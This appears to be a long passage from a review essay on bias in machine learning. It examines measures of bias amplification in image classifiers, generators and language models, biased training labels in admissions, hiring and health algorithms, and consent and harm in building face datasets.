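Amplification varied a lot around these averages. The bias grew for only 46% of the verbs, but for 66% of the objects. Very skewed labels tended to become more skewed, with a mean amplification of 0.072 for verbs and 0.081 for objects. In the training data, men were 40% of the people serving, but they were only 12% in the predictions. Among people tuning instruments, the men's share rose from 88% to 100%.

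### The corpus-level correction

The researchers also tried to remove the amplification without retraining the models. For each activity or object, their method requires men's share of the predictions to stay within 0.05 of men's share in the training data. Because the rule applies to shares across many pictures, the method processes a whole batch together. Using a technique called Lagrangian relaxation, it runs the original model on each picture and counts the predicted men and women for each label. Where the counts break the rule, it adds a penalty to the over-predicted gender and runs the model again, for up to 100 rounds. The penalties change the closest decisions first, so the model loses little accuracy.

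These are the results on the test pictures.

| | imSitu before | imSitu after | COCO before | COCO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Labels with bias more than 0.05 above training | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |
| Recognition score (%) | 24.14 | 24.01 | 45.40 | 45.38 |

The correction removed 40.5% of the mean amplification in imSitu and 47.5% in COCO, with almost no loss in recognition performance. For cooking, it raised men's share only from 16% to 20%, well short of the 33% in the training data. It worked least well on labels that had little bias in training. Zhao and colleagues think the bias in those cases comes from the features of the images, which a general penalty can't remove. The method doesn't use the correct labels for new images, but it assumes that their gender ratios match the training data. If a hospital or a shop had a different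 mix of men and women, the correction would push the predictions towards the wrong gender ratio.

### Ovens, keyboards and a threshold

Wang and Russakovsky examined the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released for COCO and found several faults in the measure. One is that it treats half as the neutral point, so it counts an object as associated with men whenever they appear in more than half of its pictures. But men appear in 71% of all the pictures and only 56% of those with ovens, so ovens are associated with women. The model strengthened that association, lowering men's share of its predicted oven pictures by 10 percentage points, but the measure scored this as −0.10, a reduction in bias.

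The measure also combines two kinds of error. A model might wrongly predict a keyboard in a picture of a man, or wrongly label a person pictured with a keyboard as a man. Men appeared in 70% of the keyboard pictures in the data and 83% in the predictions, and either error could cause that increase. When Wang and Russakovsky separated the two, they found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely for men, in 0.20% of their pictures when the correct figure was 0.32%. But among pictures that did contain a keyboard, it labelled 78% of the people as men. The amplification therefore came from predicting gender, and retraining the object recognition part of the system would not have fixed it.

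A third problem is that similar errors can get very different scores. Suppose a label applies to 40 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in another. One model misses all 10 in the second group, which raises the first group's share of positive predictions from 80% to 100%. Another model wrongly labels the remaining 10 people in the first group, which raises that share only to 83%. Each model makes ten errors that strengthen the same association, but the first scores 0.20 and the second 0.033.

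The finding about the decision threshold affects the original result most. The COCO model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, although only 71.2% showed men. Wang and Russakovsky changed the threshold for "man" so that the overall share of "man" predictions matched the data. Mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the correction by Zhao and colleagues had reduced it only to 0.021.

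In COCO, most objects appear more often with men than with women, so a model that predicts "man" slightly too often will appear to amplify bias for most objects. The share of men in the predictions was 4.4 percentage points too high, close to the measured amplification of 4.0. Much of that amplification therefore probably came from a general tendency to predict "man" too often, rather than from dozens of separate stereotypes growing stronger.

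The model still added the tilt, since the data did not contain it. And an average near zero doesn't show that every association matches the data. Zhao and colleagues found that the model linked knives, forks and spoons with women more strongly than the data did, and a stricter threshold for "man" would tend to strengthen that link. A single threshold also can't explain the imSitu results, where serving shifted towards women and tuning towards men.

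### A measure with a direction

Wang and Russakovsky proposed a replacement that compares each group's predictions with that group's own base rate. For each pair of a group a and a label t, the measure first determines whether the two occur together more often in the training data than they would by chance. It then calculates how far the model's predictions depart from the data. A departure that strengthens the existing association counts as positive and one that weakens it as negative. The result is the average over all pairs:

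BiasAmp = (1 / |A||T|) Σ [y Δ + (1 − y)(−Δ)]

|A| is the number of groups and |T| the number of labels. The value of y is 1 if P(a, t) > P(a)P(t) and 0 otherwise. The difference Δ has two versions, and the measure reports them separately:

- From group to label, Δ = P(predicted t | a) − P(t | a). This shows whether a person's group affects the predicted label.
- From label to group, Δ = P(predicted a | t) − P(a | t). This shows whether the label affects the predicted group.

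In the painting example, the gender-only rule raised the rate of "painting" by 25 points for women and lowered it by 25 points for men. Men are less likely than average to be painting, so that drop also strengthens the association and counts as +25 points. The amplification from group to label is therefore 0.25.

The researchers tested the new measure by training a model on COCO and hiding more and more of each person. This should reduce the influence of gender on the predicted objects, but Zhao and colleagues' measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019. Under the new measure, amplification from gender to objects fell slightly, from 0.001 to −0.005. The increase was in amplification from objects to gender, which rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because a model that can't see the person has to guess gender from the surroundings.

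When nothing was hidden, amplification from gender to objects was 0.0009, with a margin of error of 0.0017, so on average it was indistinguishable from zero. Only the predictions of gender clearly amplified bias. Wang and Russakovsky note that a developer can eliminate this kind of amplification by not predicting gender, and they think few applications have a good reason to predict it.

Correcting bias amplification in one direction can worsen it in the other. The Equalizer, a captioning model designed to get words such as "man" and "woman" right, corrected those words in some captions but made new errors related to the person's gender in the rest of the sentence.

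### Later measures

The directional measure is calculated for one label at a time, but a model can also use combinations of labels. For example, a computer and a keyboard together may reveal more about gender than either does alone. Dora Zhao, Jerone Andrews and Alice Xiang measured amplification for sets of labels in *Men Also Do Laundry* (2023). They also criticised earlier measures for averaging positive and negative values, which can cancel out and make a model with many changed associations look unbiased.

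A different problem is that the directional formula can miss a gap the model creates from balanced data. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men in a dataset are painting, and that a model predicts painting for 60% of the women and 40% of the men. Because the data contains no association between gender and painting, the formula gives both groups' differences the same sign. The differences of plus 10 and minus 10 points cancel, so the score is zero despite the 20-point gap.

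Tianlu Wang and colleagues had already proposed a way round this in 2019. They trained a second classifier to predict a person's gender from the first model's outputs, and compared its accuracy with that of predictions from the true labels. If gender is easier to predict from the outputs than from the labels, the model has added bias. This method works on balanced data and takes many labels into account at once, but it doesn't show the direction of amplification, and the score depends on how good the second classifier is. Tokas, Nair and Kerner have since developed a version that measures the two directions separately.

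### Image generators and mismatched captions

A model that generates images has no correct answer to match, so researchers have to decide which training images to compare with its output. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) show in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* how much the measured amplification depends on this choice. They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned images from the public dataset LAION. For each of 62 occupations, they used four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. They then compared the share of women in these images with the share in 500 training images whose captions mentioned the occupation.

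The paper measures amplification as |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. The result is positive when the generated images are further from an even split than the training images are. The average was 12.57 percentage points, which suggests substantial amplification. In the paper's example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% in the generated ones.

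But the captions differed from the prompts. More than half of the captions stated the person's gender, and people seem to mention it more when it is unexpected. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. When captions mentioned no gender, only 10% of the training images of engineers showed women, the same share as in the generated images. The same occupation word could also mean different things. In captions, "president" often referred to the head of a company or club, while the generator usually produced a national leader.

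Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training images that were closer to the prompts, and finally used the training captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
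| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as prompts, only those that do not state gender | 2.05 |

The fall from 12.57 to 4.35 is good evidence that most of the apparent amplification came from how the comparison was made. The figure of 0.68 is less impressive than it looks, because many of those prompts specified a gender, and the generator showed the specified gender 98% of the time. The more informative result is 2.05, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

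Some amplification also remained for particular prompts. With both conditions applied, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Changing a few words could reverse the bias, as when portraits of attorneys showed mostly men but images of attorneys "at work" showed mostly women.

This is the most careful comparison with training data among the studies of generative models discussed here, but it has limits. It treats an even split as neutral, as Zhao and colleagues did. It also leaves out occupations whose bias changed direction, so it would omit one that went from 60% women to 20%. The researchers determined gender with CLIP, an image model whose text component is also part of Stable Diffusion. CLIP's training data isn't public, so they couldn't tell how much bias came from that data.

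Someone who types a short prompt still gets images of engineers that are more skewed than the training images as a whole. Knowing the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

### Language models and the wrong baseline

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that language models amplify human bias rather than just reproduce it, so cleaner data is unlikely to be enough to remove the bias. It says that studies typically find stronger effects in models' outputs than in the training data or in the people who produced it.

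Of these two comparisons, only the one with the training data tests for amplification in the sense used here. A model may show a stronger bias than volunteers in a psychology experiment because its training text was more biased than the volunteers were. One of the studies they cite, on image generators by Bianchi and colleagues, used real-world statistics as its baseline, according to Seshadri and colleagues. It can show that a generator's output is more skewed than the workforce, but the cause could be either the training images or the model.

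Marin-Llobet and colleagues have better evidence for a related claim, that models can acquire biases that were never in their data. In one experiment, language models developed preferences between invented social groups. Because the groups were invented, the models could not have learned opinions about them from the training text.

Wang and Russakovsky compared a fill-in-the-blank language model's choice of pronouns with three baselines. The model amplified bias relative to an even split, with a score of 0.137, but not relative to employment statistics. Relative to English Wikipedia, on which the model had partly trained, the score was 0.037, with a margin of error of 0.031. The Wikipedia baseline is the closest of the three to the right comparison, and it gives weak evidence of a small effect.

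In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) studied a medical language model that predicts missing words and was trained on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black male" or "white male" into 98 sentences from the notes and compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "refused", "requested" and "agitated". There were 32 statistically significant differences between racial groups, and in 21 of them the model gave the word a higher probability for the group whose notes used it less often. Soetan concludes that the model itself generated most of the bias, through amplification, and that rebalancing the data would probably not be enough.

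But reversing an association is different from amplifying it. The word "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in white patients' notes, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. If the notes portray Black patients as uncooperative, the model weakened or reversed that association. A reversal can still be harmful. Soetan argues that the model tends to portray Black patients as passive, because it also gave lower probabilities to "requested" and "agreed". The 11 differences that matched the direction of the data might include some amplification, but the audit compared only the directions of the differences, not their sizes.

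The baseline is also doubtful. The word counts cover all the notes of a racial group, whereas the model's probabilities are for one position in a particular sentence. Soetan acknowledges this limitation and notes that explicit descriptions of race may be rare in such sentences. The counts also depend on the race in each patient's hospital record, but the model had only the text. If a note didn't mention that a patient was Black, the model had no direct way to link the word "Black" with the rest of the note.

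The numbers are also fragile. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests that each step is a single occurrence in 2,100 words. Some of the opposite directions rest on tiny differences, such as 5.38 against 5.17 for "agreed". The audit reports 32 significant differences, but its detailed tables list 17. The audit gives reason to investigate ClinicalBERT further, but it doesn't demonstrate amplification.

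### What a sound demonstration requires

To demonstrate amplification, a researcher needs a baseline from the model's own training data, using cases like those in the test. For a classifier, the baseline can be a held-out part of the same collection. For a generator, it has to come from training examples whose captions resemble the prompts. Employment statistics or survey answers can't replace this baseline, although they are useful for judging whether the output is acceptable.

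The measure has to account for some groups being more common than others, and it has to separate the influence of group on label from the influence of label on group. Researchers should report results for individual labels as well as the average. If a model uses a decision threshold, they should either set it so that the overall rate of positive predictions matches the rate in the data or report results for several thresholds. Otherwise, a model's general tendency to predict "man" may look like many separate stereotypes.

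Training one model isn't enough to measure amplification, because two runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce models with nearly the same accuracy but quite different amplification. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of network five times each on CelebA and found that the ranges of results overlapped too much to say which type was fairer. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported results without any margin of error.

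The labels have to be reliable too. If annotators or an automatic tool misjudge gender more often in generated pictures than in training pictures, the difference in error rates will look like a change in bias.

Even a study that meets all these conditions shows only that amplification occurred. To find out which part of the learning process caused it, a researcher has to keep the data fixed and change one part at a time, as Hooker and colleagues did with pruning, and then compare each resulting model's predictions with the training data.

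## The view that a faithful sample of an unequal society teaches the inequality

Studies of amplification usually treat the training labels as correct and measure how far a model departs from them. On the third view, the labels are often the problem. Suppose a bank's loan officers spent twenty years refusing creditworthy people from one district. A classifier trained on a complete file of their decisions will learn to refuse people from that district, and more of the same decisions will only make it more confident.

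*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) applies this argument to hiring and American anti-discrimination law. It describes how an algorithm can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers without any programmer intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives examples. If an employer has always rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, software trained on those decisions may learn to reject them too. If managers have underrated disabled workers who performed as well as their colleagues, software trained on those ratings may learn to predict that disabled workers will perform worse.

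Researchers often call this historical bias. It differs from a skewed sample, though one employer can cause both. A firm that discriminated for years will have unfair assessments of the people it hired and few records of the people it turned away.

### Equal need, unequal records

A small example shows why a larger dataset doesn't help. In a city, 80% of people belong to group A and 20% to group B, and 30% of each group need extra medical care. Doctors record every case of need in group A but only half of those in group B, perhaps because people in B find it harder to get an appointment. A model learns from these records how common need is in each group.

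A sample of 1,000 people in exact proportion contains 800 from A and 200 from B. On average, 240 people from A and 60 from B need care, but the records show 240 and 30. The model therefore estimates need at 30% in A and 15% in B. If the city hands out places in a care programme according to the records, B gets 30 of every 270 places, or 11%, although it has 20% of the need.

The next table shows the model's estimate for group B as the sample grows, with a 95% margin of error in percentage points.

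| People in the sample | People from B | Estimate from the faulty records | Estimate from corrected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 15% ± 4.9 | 30% ± 6.4 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 15% ± 0.5 | 30% ± 0.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 15% ± 0.05 | 30% ± 0.06 |

If p is the true rate of need and r is the fraction of it that doctors record, the estimate from n people converges to rp, with a standard error of √(rp(1 − rp)/n). More data shrinks the standard error, but the estimate stays too low by p(1 − r), which is 15 points here. Sampling equal numbers from A and B wouldn't reduce that error either. Correcting the records raises r to 1, and then 200 people from B give a far better estimate than two million did before.

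### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s, St George's, a London medical school, built a close real-life equivalent. It had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first round of screening, hoping to save work and make the process more consistent. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how he analysed staff's choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

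The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was using the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Collier recalls asking Evans to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19, which would have meant an interview, to 37, which would have meant a rejection. Collier changed sex and race together, so the two scores don't show how much each mattered, but Evans told him that the program penalised applicants much more heavily for being non-white than for being female.

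Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the bias was proven, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). The school revised its procedures and offered places to three people it had rejected.

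More representative data would not have helped. Franglen worked from the school's own decisions about its own applicants, and data can hardly get closer to the population served. The program passed the obvious test of agreeing with the panel because the panel had the same bias. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong.

A correlation of 90–95% suggests that most of the bias came from the panel. It doesn't quite establish Lowry and Macpherson's conclusion that the program added no new bias, since the remaining disagreements could have fallen mainly on women or minority applicants.

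Other schools' records would probably have been no better. St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had names that didn't sound European, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* later followed 6,901 people who had applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, after the researchers allowed for qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names. A model trained on decisions from the whole country could have learned to react to names too.

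### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's abandoned hiring software is harder to interpret. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with the project. In 2014 the company set up a team to automate the search for good candidates, which grew to about a dozen people in Edinburgh. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, and had the software rate applicants from one to five stars. The training data was ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men.

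By 2015 Amazon had realised that its system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but other words could still indicate gender. The models scored résumés higher for verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

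Dastin doesn't report what labels the models were trained to predict, though people often cite the case as an example of a model learning from biased decisions. The labels affect what the remedy should be. Suppose the models predicted who got hired, and Amazon had hired 10% of the men who applied and 10% of the women. The word "women's" would then have been a poor predictor of whether an applicant was hired, however few women applied. A penalty for the word would suggest that past hiring was unequal or that the applicants differed in some other way, and adding more of the same records would not remove it.

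The models may instead have looked for résumés that resembled those of existing engineers. In that case, a shortage of women would be enough to cause the penalty, even if every past decision had been fair, and more résumés from women engineers might have helped. Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, favours this explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, arguing that software searching for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

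Bias was only one reason the project failed. Faults in the data also led the models to often recommend unqualified people, and the results were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

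In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) changed the labels and kept the rest of the system the same, a test that neither of these cases includes. They studied a commercial product that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

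The study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function.

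The cause was that the programme was meant for people who needed care, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost, as a proxy for need. It treated the two groups almost equally in predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But a Black patient cost $1,801 less than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions understated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'.

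All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting care because of transport, work or child care. The researchers also point to distrust of the health system and to how doctors treat Black patients. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

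To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers ran a simulation. They repeatedly replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No working model achieved this result, and the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

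Their experiments with different labels are a better guide to what retraining can do. They trained three models the same way on two-thirds of the data, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
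|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

The first row is also relevant to the case for representative data. The commercial algorithm's developers trained it on a national dataset, whereas the new cost model learned from the hospital's own patients, the population it would serve. The new model selected a smaller share of Black patients, 14.1% compared with 17.7%. This comparison gives no sign that local data helped, though it doesn't show that local data made the bias worse, because the two models differed in other ways.

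The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, and kept the sample, the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Because only the label changed, this is the clearest evidence in the section's three cases that the label caused most of the bias.

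This measurement could have missed some of the bias. A chronic condition enters the records only if someone diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness. If so, the new label also understates Black patients' needs, though by less than cost did.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who eventually joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

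Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that other manufacturers would change their labels too. But in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, an interview from 2023, Obermeyer still described the bias as present in many of the algorithms used for this purpose. In June 2026 the health policy organisation KFF invited him to discuss how far the industry had come, in a podcast episode titled *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

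### Finding a fault in the labels

People who favour representative data can accept most of this and ask for valid labels as well. They reply that nobody can find a faulty label without data on the people it misdescribes.

In the example of the two groups, suppose the city pays doctors to re-examine 1,000 people, sampled in exact proportion to the population, and compare the results with the records. They will find about 30 unrecorded cases among the 200 people from B and none in A, a difference that is hard to miss. If the sample includes only 10 people from B, they can expect one or two unrecorded cases, which could easily be chance. If it includes nobody from B, the records will look complete.

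The hospital study depended on this kind of coverage. It had both laboratory results and bills for thousands of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues left patients of other races out of their main comparison and acknowledge that their approach couldn't examine combinations of racial and ethnic identities. Cost may understate need in some of those groups too.

Even data that covers every group isn't enough if nobody records who belongs to which group. After the St George's case, the commission recommended adding a question about race to the national application form. A school's share of minority students is hard to interpret without the minority share of its applicants, which nobody could calculate without that question. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them on the form.

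This reply implies that representative data is necessary for detecting some label faults, but not that it is enough to correct them. Once the city's doctors have found the missing cases, they still have to correct the records.

### When better labels are available

Researchers disagree about how often such a correction is possible. Obermeyer and colleagues call label biases fixable, while Barocas and Selbst write that there is often no obvious way to remove the effects of past discrimination from historical data. Both can be right about different kinds of record. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests to use instead of cost. St George's had no record of how the applicants it rejected would have done as students, so exam results could have replaced the panel's grades only for those the panel let in. The school would have had to create new labels, for example by asking new assessors to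 grade old applications with names and birthplaces removed.

Employers have to define a "good" worker before they can use software to find one, and Barocas and Selbst point out that reasonable definitions can have very different effects on protected groups. In his slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas treats the need for a definition as an opportunity, because writing one down lets people debate the values behind it.

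Collecting data from more people can help when a model's training set includes too little about a group, but correcting a label that understates a group's need or ability requires a better measurement. Arrest records also require a better measurement, and they can influence where police patrol next.

Neither remedy works when the data is complete, the labels are correct and the inequality is real. Barocas and Selbst give the example of Evolv, a company whose software predicted how soon employees would leave their jobs. It found that the distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, using distance could exclude applicants of some races more than others, even if those who lived further away really did leave sooner. Evolv decided not to use it, but other companies did. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious rule for deciding when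 a useful predictor is too closely tied to race, and more accurate data would not provide one.

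## The view that being added to a dataset can do people harm

Developers collect more varied data, adjust training and correct labels to make a classifier work better. Some critics object that the people it classifies may not want it to work better. A more accurate system can be used against the people it newly recognises. Collecting their data can exploit them, and the system may sort them into categories they reject.

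### Who gains when face recognition improves

In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), Nabil Hassein, a programmer who wants to abolish police and prisons, asks who would benefit from software that reliably identifies Black people. He accepts that such software often fails on Black faces, and sympathises with Joy Buolamwini, who had to wear a white mask before her own art project would detect her. But he worries most about how police use the technology. Law enforcement face databases already covered about half of American adults, partly because they drew on driver's licence photos. Baltimore police had used face recognition to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death.

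Hassein expects police to keep using such systems against Black people, so better recognition would mainly make Black people easier to track. The essay calls for banning police from using the technology. Until then, being hard to recognise offers some protection, and programmers could help by developing ways to fool the software.

How much being left out of the training data protects people depends on the kind of mistake the software makes. A protester stays anonymous if the software finds no match for their face, but if it matches the face to somebody else, that person may become a suspect. Many of the algorithms NIST tested were especially prone to false matches on African American faces, so their mistakes don't reliably hide Black people.

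Greater accuracy doesn't resolve Hassein's objection either. Suppose police photograph 1,000 people at a protest. Their old software names 500 of them correctly and misidentifies 20 as people who weren't there. New software names 900 correctly and misidentifies only 2. It wrongly names 18 fewer people, but it gives police the names of 400 more protesters. Woody Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science quoted in Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, calls the technology "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".

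Audits for bias can make this harm worse if people treat a good result as permission to use a product. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn against proposed laws that would rely on audits this way, although the team included Buolamwini and Gebru, who had carried out the Gender Shades audit. They tested Microsoft and Amazon products on photographs of 80 celebrities. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups was at most half a percentage point for labelling gender, which earlier audits had covered, but about 29 points for estimating age. The companies may have fixed only what auditors had publicly tested. Raji and colleagues think a failed audit can be a reason to stop a product, but that passing an audit can't justify using one.

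### Labels that people did not choose

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 research papers on software that infers gender from faces. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having only two categories, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable, and 60.3% treated it as a matter of physical features. Software built on those assumptions is likely to mislabel transgender people, and it has no correct label for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

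The consequences depend on how gender recognition is used. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* describes ticket machines in Berlin that used it to give women a discount. Some of the papers Keyes read proposed alerting an operator when a person of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. The operator might question the person or call the police, and trans people already face violence from the public and the police.

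Keyes counted the assumptions in papers, not the errors of working products, and calls for tests on pictures of trans people. Keyes cites one study that compared a product's gender labels with how Twitter users described themselves. The labels conflicted with the descriptions of 18% of those who used words such as "wife" or "mother" and 14% of those who used words such as "husband" or "dad".

Adding trans people to the training set would make it more representative, and Keyes reports that researchers had tried this and, strictly speaking, succeeded. But the software still assigns a gender from a person's appearance, and Keyes holds that people's own knowledge of their gender should come first. More pictures can't supply that knowledge. Keyes advises designers to ask people their gender, or to use whatever they were estimating from gender directly. An advertiser, for example, could use a customer's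 interests.

This objection seems to conflict with the need to use group labels to detect discrimination. Asking people to describe themselves, as the commission recommended after the St George's case, avoids much of the conflict. Keyes's objection is also weaker for studies of generated images, because the people pictured don't exist and so a label can't contradict how they see themselves.

### A million faces from Flickr

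In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to make face recognition fairer. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) argue in *Diversity in Faces* that the problem lies mainly in how developers train these systems, not in the technology itself. They took about 970,000 face pictures from a public collection of 100 million Flickr photos. For each face they recorded ten sets of measurements and labels, including the distances between features, skin colour, and estimated age and gender. Other researchers could use these to measure how diverse their own data was.

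Two months later, NBC News reported that IBM had not asked the people in the pictures. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported that many photographers had never imagined such a use. IBM replied that the dataset was for research and would help improve accuracy. HealthBlawg's *IBM’s Facial Recognition Database* (2019) called the coverage hyperbole, because the photographs carried Creative Commons licences that permit reuse. The licences are a reasonable defence against a charge of copying pictures without permission, but they came from the uploaders, who were often not the people pictured. Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) reports that IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but this is of little use to people who don't know they are in the dataset.

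In 2020 Illinois residents, including Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst. An Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect biometric data such as scans of face geometry. IBM argued that the law exempts photographs. In *Vance v. IBM* (2020), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the exemption did not cover measurements taken from photographs, and let most of the claims proceed.

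The case against IBM later ended by agreement, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. Microsoft and Amazon won because their conduct did not take place mainly in Illinois and they had not used the dataset to improve their products. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) reports that Google settled on unspecified terms in October 2025. None of these outcomes decided whether IBM broke the law by making the dataset.

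The evidence in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) shows how hard such data is to control. IBM's terms allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited identifying anyone. A Microsoft contractor nevertheless obtained a copy of the dataset while looking for pictures to compare face recognition products, including one Microsoft was considering buying. He found the pictures unsuitable, but Microsoft could not later confirm where he had stored them. The dataset included 24 photographs by Janecyk, who often photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago and didn't know the names of most of the people in his pictures. Those strangers probably never learned that IBM had measured their faces.

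### Five-dollar gift cards

Balancing a dataset puts most of the burden on the groups it underrepresents. Raji and colleagues faced this problem when they built a test from pictures of celebrities, none of whom had agreed to take part. They wanted equal numbers of pictures of darker- and lighter-skinned people, but their source had 338,896 pictures of white celebrities and 29,613 of Black ones. They estimate that a picture from the Black group was twice as likely to end up in the test. Judging by their own numbers, it was about 11 times as likely, since they needed 800 pictures from each group.

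In 2019, Google was collecting face scans for its Pixel 4 phone, which owners would unlock with their faces. Google said it needed the scans to build "fairness" into the feature, according to Engadget's *Contractors say they were told to lie while collecting Pixel 4 face* (2019). The staffing firm Randstad employed the people who collected the scans, and that October the New York Daily News and The Guardian published some of these workers' accounts.

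The workers alleged that they were told to look for people with darker skin, and to approach students and homeless people because a $5 gift card was more likely to tempt them. One former contractor said managers chose homeless people because they were the least likely to talk to the media. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019) quotes workers' further allegations that they called the scan a "selfie game" and pressed people to sign consent forms without reading them. 9to5Google reported a source's claim that workers were supposed to answer "not really" if people asked whether the phone was taking a video.

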